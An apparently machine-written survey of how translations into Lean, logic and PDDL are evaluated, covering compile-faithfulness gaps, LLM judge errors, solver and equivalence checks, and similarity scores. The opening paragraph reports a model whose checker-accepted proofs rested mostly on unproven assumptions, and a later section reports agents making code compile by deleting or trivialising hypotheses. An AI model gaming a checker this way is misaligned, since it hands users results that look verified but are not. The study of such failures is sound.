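With feedback from the checker, the share of accepted proofs rose from 56% to 80% across the five models, and the two strongest exceeded 97%. But an accepted proof may contain few steps that the model derived itself. On 146 pairs for which both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna had accepted proofs, assumptions covered about 7% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's. The checker accepted Luna's proofs largely because the solver could confirm what Luna had assumed without proof.

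## How much of the gap between compiling and faithful translations is real error

A program such as ELK can check the steps of a proof, but people or LLM judges must decide which compiling translations are faithful. The *compile-faithfulness gap* is the share of all outputs that compile but that the judges reject. A large gap suggests that a system often writes Lean that compiles but makes the wrong claim. The gap can overstate the number of errors, though, because judges also reject good translations and some of the original statements are faulty.

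In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for eight systems and tried to work out how much of each gap came from wrong translations.

### Eight systems and 227 statements

The statements come from four graduate-level textbooks, with 97 statements in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, so there are no reference translations. Each system had to write a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof.

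If the theorem compiled, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compared it with the English and graded it from 0 to 10. A 10 meant that the two matched, a 9 meant a tiny mismatch, and a 7 or 8 meant a noticeable difference, such as a conclusion that was too weak. A translation was accepted only if both judges gave it at least 9. GPT-5.2's grade usually determined the outcome, since Gemini also accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

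Seven of the eight systems translated each statement in a single attempt. Two were general models, three were trained to translate into Lean, and two were trained to prove theorems. The eighth was an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could get a draft from a specialised model, look up names in Mathlib, and compile its attempts and read the error messages.

| System | Compile rate | Accepted | Gap in points | Accepted share of compiling outputs |
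|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 66% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 37% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 30% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 47% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 68% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 95% |

The results for StepFun and the two Kimina models cover 217 statements, because the recorded input for the other ten did not match the benchmark. The two provers did badly partly because they often wrote tactics, reasoning or malformed declarations, although the prompt asked only for a statement.

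The gap measures how far a compile rate overstates success, not how well a system translates. The agent has the largest gap, yet it produced more than twice as many accepted translations as any other system. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the smallest gap, but only 29% of its outputs compiled, so its gap could be at most 29 points. StepFun and Kimina-Prover have the same gap, although the judges accepted 68% of StepFun's compiling outputs and only 42% of Kimina-Prover's.

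The size of the gap also depends on the grade a translation needs to count as faithful. When Zhang and colleagues varied the required grade from 7 to 10, the agent's gap ranged from 24.7 to 37.9 points.

### A set that contains only the zero matrix

One of the algebra statements is that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The usual proof takes one line. For any matrix A in G, its inverse is also in G, so their product, the identity, is in G.

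The agent translated closure under inverses as:

`A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G`

This looks like a word-for-word translation, but Mathlib defines A⁻¹ for every square matrix, setting it to the zero matrix when A has no true inverse. In ordinary mathematics only some matrices have an inverse, so a reader takes "closed under inverses" to imply that every matrix in G has one.

Let G contain only the zero matrix. G is nonempty, and it is closed under products because zero times zero is zero. It also satisfies the agent's condition on inverses, because Mathlib's inverse of zero is zero. But G does not contain the identity matrix, so the Lean theorem is false. The theorem needs a further hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible.

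Gemini gave this translation 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, so it was one of the agent's rejected outputs. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. The Lean looks correct when read as ordinary mathematics, and only someone who knows how Mathlib defines the inverse will see the error.

Both judges caught a more serious error in the agent's version of a theorem from topology. The theorem says that a complex function g on a region has a logarithm if g is never zero and g turns every loop in the region into a loop that can be shrunk to a point without passing through zero. For the second condition, the agent required only that for every loop γ in the region, there is some loop γ₀ that can be shrunk to a point, without connecting γ₀ to γ. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies as γ₀, so the condition is always true.

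The remaining claim is that g has a logarithm whenever it is never zero, which is false for g(z) = z on the complex plane without zero. Both judges gave the translation a 4, and the three reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3.

### How often people agreed with the judges

Zhang and colleagues checked the judges in three audits. The reviewers used the same scale and treated a 9 or 10 as faithful.

In one audit, a reviewer read a random sample of 70 of the agent's accepted translations and confirmed 67. In another, three reviewers who had not seen the judges' grades read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the judges' test. A majority agreed with 54 of the rejections and overturned 13.

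For the third audit, the same three reviewers scored translations of 60 randomly chosen statements by Harmonic's system Aristotle. One translation was missing. The other 59 turned out as follows:

| | Majority found it faithful | Majority found it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' test accepted it | 44 | 2 |
| Judges' test rejected it | 3 | 10 |

The test's verdicts matched the reviewers' on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%, 95% confidence interval 82% to 96%). LeanScorer, an existing automatic scorer that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same translations, matched the reviewers on 45.

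Only 2 of the 46 acceptances were wrong, compared with 3 of the 13 rejections. The rejection figure understates the test's error rate because six of the 13 rejected translations had not compiled, and the rules required reviewers to count those as unfaithful whatever they meant. Among the seven that did compile, the majority of reviewers overturned three rejections. The audit of the agent is a better guide because it covers 67 rejected translations that compiled. The majority overturned 19% of those rejections.

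The reviewers are not a perfect standard either. One of the two wrong acceptances concerned a proof that a map between groups is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean theorem stated only that the map is injective. In Lean, the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism, but the reviewers disagreed about whether this counts as stating it and gave scores of 7, 10 and 6. Both judges gave 10.

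A later check in Lean also revealed an error in a translation that both judges and two of the three reviewers had accepted. The textbook statement was about infinite series and assumed only ordinary convergence. Aristotle, the agent's counterpart, translated it using a Lean term that requires absolute convergence, which means the sum stays the same in any order.

The three reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, often disagreed. Of the agent's 67 rejected translations, one reviewer judged 22 faithful, while another judged only 8 faithful of the 62 they scored. All three reviewers scored 44 of the accepted Aristotle translations but unanimously confirmed only 32 of them. The 96% agreement on accepted outputs therefore depends on using a majority vote.

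### Translation errors, judge errors and defective statements

The judges may reject a translation that compiles because it makes the wrong claim or because they misjudged it. They may also reject it because the original statement is defective, in which case it is unclear what a good translation would be.

Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 statements as defective. Nine are false as written in the textbooks. Seven lost necessary context when the team extracted them; one, for example, mentions an interval "as above". The other two use the term "matrix group" without defining it.

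One of the false statements is that two continuous functions f and g from a space X to a space Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset of X and X is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The Hausdorff condition should be on Y instead. A translator can copy the mistake or correct it, and a judge could reasonably object to either.

In the human audit of the agent's translations, the reviewers confirmed 54 rejections by majority, which is 23.8% of the 227 statements. At least by the reviewers' standard, translation errors therefore account for 23.8 points of the agent's 29.5-point gap. The other 5.7 points come from the 13 rejections that the reviewers overturned.

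Nobody had audited the other seven systems in this way, so Zhang and colleagues used newer models to review those systems' rejected outputs. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 read each output and its textbook source, tested doubtful points in Lean, and attributed the rejection to a translation error, a judge error or a defective statement. GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the same output with access to Claude's classification. If only one model found a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol made the final decision after seeing both reviews.

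When applied to 69 rejected outputs that people had already labelled, the procedure flagged 47 of the 57 that the majority considered unfaithful. It also flagged 4 of the 12 that the majority considered faithful. A check in Lean confirmed that two of those four were real errors that the reviewers had overlooked, including one theorem that was false because it lacked the condition a ≤ b. The procedure agreed with the majority on 80% of the outputs, while pairs of human reviewers agreed on 70% to 75%. Twelve faithful outputs are too few to estimate its false-alarm rate precisely.

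The table shows how many rejections the procedure classified as translation errors.

| System | Rejected outputs that compiled | Translation errors | Gap in points | Gap due to translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 46 | 44 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Goedel-Prover | 33 | 32 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 26 | 23 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 14 | 11 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 14 | 14 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
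| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Of the 145 rejections, 132 were translation errors. Many were obvious, such as theorems that were always true, contradictory hypotheses, or `True` in place of a real condition. Wrong translations make up most of the gap for each of these systems except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had only three rejections. Defective statements also explain little of the agent's gap, since excluding them reduces it only from 29.5 to 27.8 points.

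### Repairing until the code compiles

The agent's translations compiled far more often than those GPT-5.2 wrote without tools, but its gap was seven times as large. To find out which tools were responsible, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent on every statement with each of the eight combinations of its three tools. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from adding each tool.

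| Tool added | Compile rate | Accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback | +49.3 | +27.2 | +22.1 |
| Search of Mathlib and the web | +9.7 | +8.5 | +1.2 |
| Draft from a specialised model | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

The effects of search on the gap and of drafts on acceptance are small enough to be due to chance, but the effect of compiler feedback is too large for that. With no tools, 54 outputs compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number of compiling outputs that the judges rejected from 9 to 76.

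Repair can lose the intended claim because the compiler complains only about code that doesn't type-check. Suppose the theorem is that 12 is the smallest positive whole number with some property P:

`P 12 ∧ ∀ m > 0, P m → 12 ≤ m`

If the compiler reports an error in the part after `∧`, the model can correct that part or delete it. Deleting it leaves:

`P 12`

This removes the error, but also the claim that 12 is the smallest. In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) also use a lost minimality condition as an example, and report that models often get their code to compile by dropping hypotheses or making them trivial.

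Some repairs preserve the meaning. In one run, the agent had to translate a statement about a nonconstant polynomial. It looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant` and `Polynomial.isConstant`, apparently found no suitable definition, and wrote instead that the polynomial's degree is not 0. This kept the condition intact, because a polynomial is constant exactly when its degree, as Lean defines it, is 0.

The agent had little reason to notice when a repair went wrong, because its run ended as soon as the code compiled. The prompt also asked it to check that the translation was faithful, but the software did not enforce this, and the judges saw only the final version. Sage, by contrast, gives the model both the compiler's messages and another model's criticism of the translation's meaning, and it stops early only if the translation passes both tests.

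Some of the 22.1 points may come from errors that were already in the first draft, rather than from repairs that changed the meaning. For example, a draft might omit a hypothesis and also misspell a name. Without feedback, it fails to compile and doesn't count towards the gap. With feedback, the agent corrects the spelling and the code compiles, so the missing hypothesis adds to the gap even though the repair didn't change the meaning. The experiment compared only the final outputs, so it can't separate these errors from ones that repair introduced.

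The version of the agent with all three tools failed on 44 statements for which another version produced an accepted translation. On 34 of those, its output compiled but failed the judges' test. GPT-5.2 was evidently able to translate these statements, though differences between runs could explain some of the failures.

Among the versions with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83% of outputs from runs of one or two steps but only 11% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. This doesn't prove that extra repairs damage a translation, because harder statements take more steps. A long run is still a useful sign that someone should read the result.

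Search seems to reduce the problem. When the agent already had compiler feedback, adding search lowered the compile rate by 5.1 points, so choosing tools by compile rate alone would have ruled it out. But the gap also shrank by 8.1 points, and acceptance rose by 3.1, though that rise could be chance. The agent also compiled its code about 30% less often, perhaps because it could look up names instead of guessing them.

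The gap also depends on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 in the agent with all three tools, the acceptance rate was 64.8% and the gap was 11.0 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the acceptance rate was similar, at 63.9%, but the gap was 26.9 points. Compiler feedback therefore doesn't always produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's.

### Translators that are better than the judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without any tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled 94.3% of the time and Claude's 96.0%, both higher than the older agent's rate with all its tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. This made little difference to the comparison, since dropping Gemini changed the results of the original eight systems by at most three statements each.

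GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude as faithful, compared with 20.7% of its own translations without tools. The share that compiled was higher than the share accepted by 11.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 12.8 points for Claude. If most of the rejections had been real errors, as they were for the older systems, about one translation in ten would have compiled but made the wrong claim.

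The review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors, one by GPT-6 Astra and three by Claude. It attributed 32 of the other 50 to the judge, 11 to defective statements, and 7 to one of these two causes. If the review missed one error in six, as it did on the older outputs, the true total would still be about five.

The clearest error was in Claude's statement of a theorem about the number of different abelian groups with n elements. The statement ranged over all the ways to define multiplication on a fixed set of n elements, but to compare two of the resulting groups, Lean silently used the set's standard multiplication for both. Every group then counted as the same, so the theorem implied that there is always exactly one, although there are two for n = 4.

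As a judge, GPT-5.2 rejected some correct translations because they used an unusual form. It also gave different grades to translations that were essentially the same. For example, both new models copied the misplaced Hausdorff condition, but GPT-5.2 gave Claude's version a 10 and GPT-6 Astra's a 4. In another case, it gave the two models' outputs a 10 and a 2 even though they were identical character for character.

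Some of this can be checked in Lean, without relying on the reviewing models. In ten pairs, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected an essentially identical one from the other model. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of these pairs. In four further cases, Lean refuted GPT-5.2's reason for rejecting a translation. For example, GPT-5.2 rejected one translation on the grounds that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the required permutation, when it was the permutation itself.

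Zhang and colleagues had the judge, GPT-5.2, grade each rejected translation five more times, but this did not solve the problem. It still rejected 37 of the 50 that the review had not classified as translation errors, and it accepted two of the four real errors in a majority of the new grades. Giving the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions didn't help either. On the older outputs, it accepted the same 8 of 16 wrongly rejected translations with or without them.

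The new models' results may be inflated, because the textbooks are public and the models may have seen these statements during training. Claude Opus 5.5 also reviewed its own translations. But GPT-6.1 Sol made the final decision whenever the two reviews disagreed about a translation error. Counting every output that either reviewer flagged would raise the total only from four to eight.

### The share of rejections that are real

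Most of a judge's rejections can become wrong even if the judge gets no worse. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful translations that the judge wrongly accepts, and f the share of faithful translations that it wrongly rejects.

Out of N compiling translations, Ne are unfaithful, and the judge correctly rejects Ne(1 − m) of them. The other N(1 − e) are faithful, and the judge wrongly rejects N(1 − e)f. The share of all rejections that are real errors is therefore

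e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose a system produces 1,000 compiling translations, and the judge accepts 10% of the unfaithful ones and rejects 10% of the faithful ones. If 300 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 79% of its 340 rejections are real errors. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so 8% of its 108 rejections are real errors.

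With these error rates for the judge, the share falls below one half when fewer than 10% of the translations are wrong. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the less likely a patient who tests positive is to have it.

The results fit this explanation, because the judge's rate of false rejections changed much less than the quality of the translations. According to the human audits, about 30% of the older agent's compiling translations were unfaithful, and the judge, GPT-5.2, wrongly rejected an estimated 8% of the faithful ones. For the new models, the reviewers attributed at least 11% or 12% to causes other than a translation error, or 8% if we count only the judge's clear mistakes.

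Under the formula, even a perfect translator whose outputs all compiled would have a gap of f, because the judge would reject that share of its correct translations. If f is 10%, that gap is 10 points, close to the measured gaps of 11.0 and 12.8. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.2's grades alone whether the new models make a few errors or almost none.

The grades could still rank systems correctly if the judge made each kind of mistake equally often for all of them. That is doubtful when two systems are close and handle defective statements differently. Three of the false statements in topology need an extra condition, such as that certain spaces are not empty. Claude added the conditions and GPT-5.2 rejected its translations, while GPT-6 Astra translated the statements literally and scored 10 each time. But on a false statement in geometry, GPT-5.2 accepted Claude's correction and rejected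 the literal version.

A different judge can wrongly reject many more faithful translations. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-122B as a judge against the reviewers' scores from the audits, using only the clearer cases, which had an average score of at least 8 or at most 5. Qwen rejected 78 of 143 translations, and 40 of those rejections were correct. At most 103 translations were therefore faithful, and Qwen wrongly rejected 38 of them, or at least 37%. With f at 37% and m still at 10%, only about half the rejections would be real even if 30% of the translations were wrong. On a larger set of textbook exercises, about 90% of Qwen's rejections were correct, so its performance on one test was a poor guide to its performance on the other.

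Nobody audited the 189 accepted translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The errors found among the rejected translations amount to 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling outputs and 1.4% of Claude's, so these figures are lower limits on the models' error rates. In the audits of the older agent and Aristotle, the reviewers disagreed with 5 of 116 acceptances. At that rate, about eight of each new model's accepted translations would be wrong, more than the review found among its rejections. The true number may be lower, because a better translator makes fewer errors for the judge to miss. It could also be higher if the remaining errors are mostly subtle, like the condition on infinite series that both judges and most of the reviewers overlooked.

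## Which tests of meaning can be trusted

An LLM judge can give different grades to identical translations. A program that compares formal statements by fixed rules would not, but it needs a second formal statement to compare against. This is usually a *reference*, a translation that somebody wrote and checked in advance. Without one, an evaluator can sometimes test how a formal statement behaves. Otherwise, a person or a language model has to compare the statement with the English.

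### Comparing formulas with a solver

In the LogicSkills benchmark, a model receives a sentence and a key that assigns a letter to each phrase, and must write one formula. Suppose the sentence is "only humans will run", with H for "is a human" and R for "will run". The reference is:

∀x (Rx → Hx)

The solver Z3 searches for a situation in which the reference and the model's formula differ in truth value. If the model wrote ¬∃x (Rx ∧ ¬Hx), meaning that there is no runner who isn't human, no such situation exists and the answer is correct. If the model wrote ∀x (Hx → Rx), Z3 can find a situation with one human who doesn't run, where the reference is true and the model's formula is false.

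Z3's verdict is a proof in either case, because Rabern and colleagues keep to the two-variable fragment of logic. The step before it is less reliable. GPT-4o extracts the formula from each model's response and standardises the notation, for instance by replacing & with ∧. In a check of 100 responses, Rabern and colleagues found one clear mistake, where a model had revised a predicate halfway through and GPT-4o kept the old version, and one doubtful case. That suggests an accuracy of 98% to 99%, but GPT-4o also did the first round of checking, and a person read only the five responses it flagged and ten others.

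Ten models produced 1,803 wrong formulas between them, and about half of these were well formed. A parser would have accepted them all.

The test can also reject a reasonable answer if the English is ambiguous. "A monkey chased every human" may mean that one monkey chased them all or that each human was chased by a possibly different monkey. The formulas for these two readings are not equivalent, so a model fails if it chooses a different reading from the reference. LogicSkills limits this problem by using fixed patterns to generate its sentences from formulas, but people don't write ordinary English this way.

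Another task in the benchmark needs no reference answer. The model receives an invalid argument and must describe a countermodel. For example, the premises might be ∀x (Fx → Gx) and Ga, and the conclusion Fa. One countermodel has two objects, 0 and 1. Only 0 is F, both are G, and the name a refers to 1, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false. There may be many others, and Z3 can check any of them directly against the definition of a countermodel.

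Of the 2,020 countermodels that failed, 73% were well formed. Usually at least one premise was false in the situation the language model described. Building countermodels also reveals a weakness that multiple-choice questions miss. GPT-4o got 86% of questions right when it had to pick which of six conclusions followed from the premises, but only 10% of its countermodels worked. The reasoning model o3 scored about 99% on both.

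### Two-way proofs in Lean

In Lean, the corresponding test is to prove the reference from the model's statement and the model's statement from the reference. BEq is one such method. Suppose the reference has the hypothesis `0 < n` for a natural number n, and the model wrote `n ≠ 0`. The two conditions are equivalent for natural numbers, so a prover should quickly prove both implications.

If the prover fails to prove two statements equivalent, the evaluator learns very little. The statements may differ, or they may be equivalent and the prover ran out of time before proving it, as could happen with the two definitions of a "perfect" set in ProofNet.

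A prover can also be too strong for this test. Suppose the reference states the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means for all numbers of at least 0, and the translation states it only for numbers of at least 1. Both statements are true, so a good prover can complete the derivation of the reference from the weaker translation by proving the reference from scratch. Any two theorems imply each other in this sense. The problem doesn't arise with the LogicSkills formulas above, because H and R could stand for anything and the formulas have to agree under every interpretation, whereas symbols such as + and ≤ have fixed meanings in Lean.

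An evaluator therefore has to restrict the prover to steps that can transform one statement into the other but can't prove the theorem itself. According to Patel and colleagues, BEq is based on *definitional equivalence*, which roughly means that two statements become the same when Lean unfolds their definitions. A restriction like this prevents many false matches but misses some real ones. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe rule-based comparisons with a reference as having high precision but low recall, meaning that the translations they accept are usually correct but they reject many other correct ones. Wang and colleagues don't give figures for BEq.

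### Comparing planning problems

PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language) is a formal language for planning. A *domain* file lists the possible actions and their effects, and a *problem* file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A planner then searches for actions that lead from the initial state to the goal. In the task considered here, the model gets the domain file and an English description, and writes the problem file.

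Different goals can describe the same result. Suppose there are three blocks and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. In every reachable state where this is true, C is on the table, nothing is on A, and the robot's hand is empty. A goal that lists all five facts is therefore equivalent to one that lists only the first two.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows for this. Its program adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then turns each problem's initial state and completed goal into a graph that connects each fact to the objects it mentions. If the objects in the two graphs can be matched so that the graphs are identical, the problems are equivalent. For a request such as "make a tower of height 3", which doesn't specify the blocks, the program compares the initial states and goals separately, so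 that any suitable choice of blocks counts as correct.

Zuo and colleagues proved that their algorithm accepts two problems if and only if they are equivalent by their definition. But somebody has to work out how to complete the goals for each domain, and Planetarium does this for only three: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms with a gripper, and painting floor tiles.

The 2024 results show that a planner's acceptance of a problem file was weak evidence at the time that the file had the intended meaning. A parser accepted 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files, and 94.4% had a valid plan, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The rest of the solvable files described a different problem.

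Not all of these errors were misunderstandings of the English. Many online versions of the block and gripper domains give each object a type, and models often added types even though the domain files in the prompt had none. When Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, accuracy rose considerably. Some of the gap between solvable and correct outputs therefore arose because models didn't follow the prescribed form, and an evaluator might prefer to count those errors separately.

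### Planning translations in 2026

Models have improved greatly since then. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on sets of about 60 problems. A file passed their automatic checks if it parsed and fitted the domain, a planner found a valid plan, and an LLM judge accepted it. If a file failed, the model could try again, up to three attempts in total.

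Where Planetarium's algorithm was available, they also used it to compare the final file with a reference. In every domain, they ran a stricter comparison that requires the same list of facts and allows only object names to differ. The table shows the results for prompts without a worked example. AutoPlanBench is another collection of planning problems, and PDDL 2.1 is a version of the language that adds time and numerical quantities.

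| Problems | Model | Passed automatic checks | Equivalent | Same facts as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Planetarium | Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | Opus 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, other domains | GPT-5.5 | 100% | – | 67% |
| AutoPlanBench, other domains | Opus 4.7 | 93% | – | 61% |
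| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | – | 7% |
| PDDL 2.1 | Opus 4.7 | 93% | – | 25% |

In the three domains where equivalence can be tested, these models have nearly closed the gap that Planetarium revealed. Repair explains little of this, since at least 93% of their first attempts were already equivalent. The sample is much smaller than Planetarium's own test set, but it doesn't seem unusually easy, because the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored only 27% on the Planetarium problems, even after repair.

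The table also shows that the stricter comparison can reject correct translations. All 60 of Opus 4.7's files for Planetarium were equivalent to the reference, but the comparison rejected 14 of them (23%) because they did not list the same facts. With one worked example in the prompt, the comparison rejected only two, probably because the example showed the model which facts the reference files usually list. In the other AutoPlanBench domains, a single example raised GPT-5.5's score from 67% to 98%.

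The low scores for PDDL 2.1 are therefore hard to interpret. If the references were correct, at least a quarter of Opus 4.7's translations were too, but nobody has built an equivalence test that could determine how many of the others were correct. Rosa and colleagues themselves warn against treating a mismatch as an error, though they also report some real mistakes, such as leaving out the quantity that the plan should minimise.

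The LLM judge missed one of these mistakes. The English description of a rover's mission included the instruction to "minimize the recharge counter". The generated file had the right goal and a counter for recharges, but no instruction to minimise the counter, so a planner could have used any number of recharges. The judge also rejected a correct file because it described a crate as both "clear" and on top of another crate. In that domain, "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate itself.

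The judge in those two cases was GPT-4.1-mini. Rosa and colleagues compared 24 of its verdicts with their own and agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. The judge accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

A judge this unreliable can make drafts worse when its comments guide repairs. In the AutoPlanBench domains without an equivalence test, 40 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 first drafts listed the same facts as the reference, but only 34 did after repair.

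### Testing a theorem by what depends on it

Programmers often test a function by running the rest of the program with it. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, apply the same idea to Lean. They remove a theorem or definition from an existing project, give a model an English description of it, and put the model's version in its place under the same name. The new version passes only if every theorem that depends on it still compiles.

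Suppose the missing theorem is that a + b = b + a, and the model writes and proves:

`a + b = a + b`

The model's statement compiles, but it can't be used in a later proof that requires swapping the two numbers. That proof's failure exposes the mistake without anyone having to compare the statement with the original.

The benchmark has 2,206 problems from five Lean projects, with an average of 41 dependent theorems each. The best of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote versions that compiled in 80.3% of cases and passed the test in 38.9%. On 389 harder problems that require writing both a proposition and its proof, GPT-5-nano's versions compiled in 75.6% of cases and passed in 1.5%.

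Kim and colleagues conclude that compile rates greatly overestimate how well models translate. That is probably true, but their own test may underestimate how well models translate. They argue that it should rarely reject a correct theorem, because the prompt gives the required name and a logically correct theorem should fit wherever the original did. They didn't measure this, and there are reasons to doubt that such rejections are rare. Suppose the original theorem is `f x = g x` and a later proof uses it to replace `f x` with `g x`. If the model writes `g x = f x`, the meaning is the same, but Lean's rewriting tactic replaces the left side of an equation with the right. It searches for `g x`, doesn't find it, and the proof fails.

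The scores give another reason for doubt. GPT-4o-mini passed on 36.7% of the problems, Llama 3.1 70B on 37.0% and GPT-5 on 37.7%. Kim and colleagues take the narrow range to mean that models struggle equally with meaning. But it would be surprising if GPT-5 were only one point better at this than GPT-4o-mini, when its versions compile 27 points more often. The scores may instead be close because many of the later proofs work only with wording very close to the original.

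The prompt shows models the code that follows the missing theorem, so they can try to match the form that code needs. When Kim and colleagues withheld the later theorems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 38.9% to 33.0%. The later code may have helped the model understand what the theorem meant, or only how to phrase it.

An unfaithful version can also pass. If a model defines a function that gives the wrong value at 0, no later proof will fail unless it involves 0. The test is less likely to miss such an error when more theorems depend on the definition, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that passing is evidence of a correct meaning but doesn't guarantee it. The test can't be used for a theorem that nothing depends on yet.

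The benchmark is also narrow for its size, since 71% of the problems come from one undergraduate text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the English descriptions from the original Lean code, which may have given it a small advantage when translating them back. The team checked ten descriptions and found no errors.

### Similarity scores

The easiest way to use a reference is to measure how closely the model's output resembles it. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers and compares the lists. Smatch++ turns each text into a graph and compares the graphs.

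*Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) tests how these scores change by making small, specific alterations to correct formulas and comparing each altered formula with the original. One alteration swaps "for all" and "there is", which turns "every student passed" into a claim about a single object. Another replaces the names of predicates and objects with letters but keeps the logical structure.

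The table gives the average scores for 1,000 formulas from the MALLS dataset. Identical formulas score 1. One of the measures, "logical equivalence", compares the truth values of two formulas.

| Change to the formula | BLEU | BERTScore | Smatch++ | "Logical equivalence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "for all" and "there is" | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Add or remove "not" | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
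| Swap "and" and "or" | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Replace names with letters | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Every measure gives a nearly perfect score to formulas with the wrong quantifier, even though swapping quantifiers changed 99.3% of the formulas. BLEU penalises a change of names far more heavily than a change from "all" to "some". Smatch++ is very sensitive to "not" but hardly at all to the other logical changes. The measure called "logical equivalence" is no better at detecting wrong quantifiers. It differs from the solver-checked equivalence in LogicSkills, where the same swap would usually fail.

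The results on Lean are similar. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, more than 70% of outputs with BLEU scores of 90 to 100 failed the test by dependent theorems, while about 30% of those with scores of 0 to 10 passed. Even if that test rejects some good translations, BLEU is clearly a poor guide to which ones will work.

Thatikonda and colleagues describe BERTScore, alone or combined with other measures, as the most reliable option because its rankings came closest to those of an LLM judge, o3-mini. Each ranked three formulas that GPT-4o had written for the same sentence. They chose o3-mini because it agreed best with three human annotators on 87 examples. But both the judge and the annotators were asked which formulas were closest to the reference, not which ones meant the same thing, so the formula ranked first could easily be wrong.

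The judge's rankings could also be odd. The paper illustrates the prompt with the sentence "all eels are fish" and three candidate formulas, one of them identical to the reference. In the output shown, o3-mini ranks that formula second.

Some newer scores take more account of logical content. For example, *Into The Limits of Logic* (Fernando Lopez-Ponce and Bel-Enguix, 2025) proposes LogicSim, a measure that considers the number of premises and their overlap with the reference. This may help to locate missing premises, but two answers can have the same number of premises and still differ in what follows from them.

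### Back-translation and LLM judges

When there is no reference, one option is to have a model translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. This avoids having to read Lean, but the return journey can hide the error. Consider the agent's translation of "closed under inverses" in *Beyond Compilation*:

`A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G`

A model that translated this back into English would probably write "G is closed under inverses", which matches the textbook. The error lies in how Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none, which doesn't appear in the English phrase. Back-translation can therefore make an incorrect formal statement look consistent with its source. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism, though they don't measure how often this happens.

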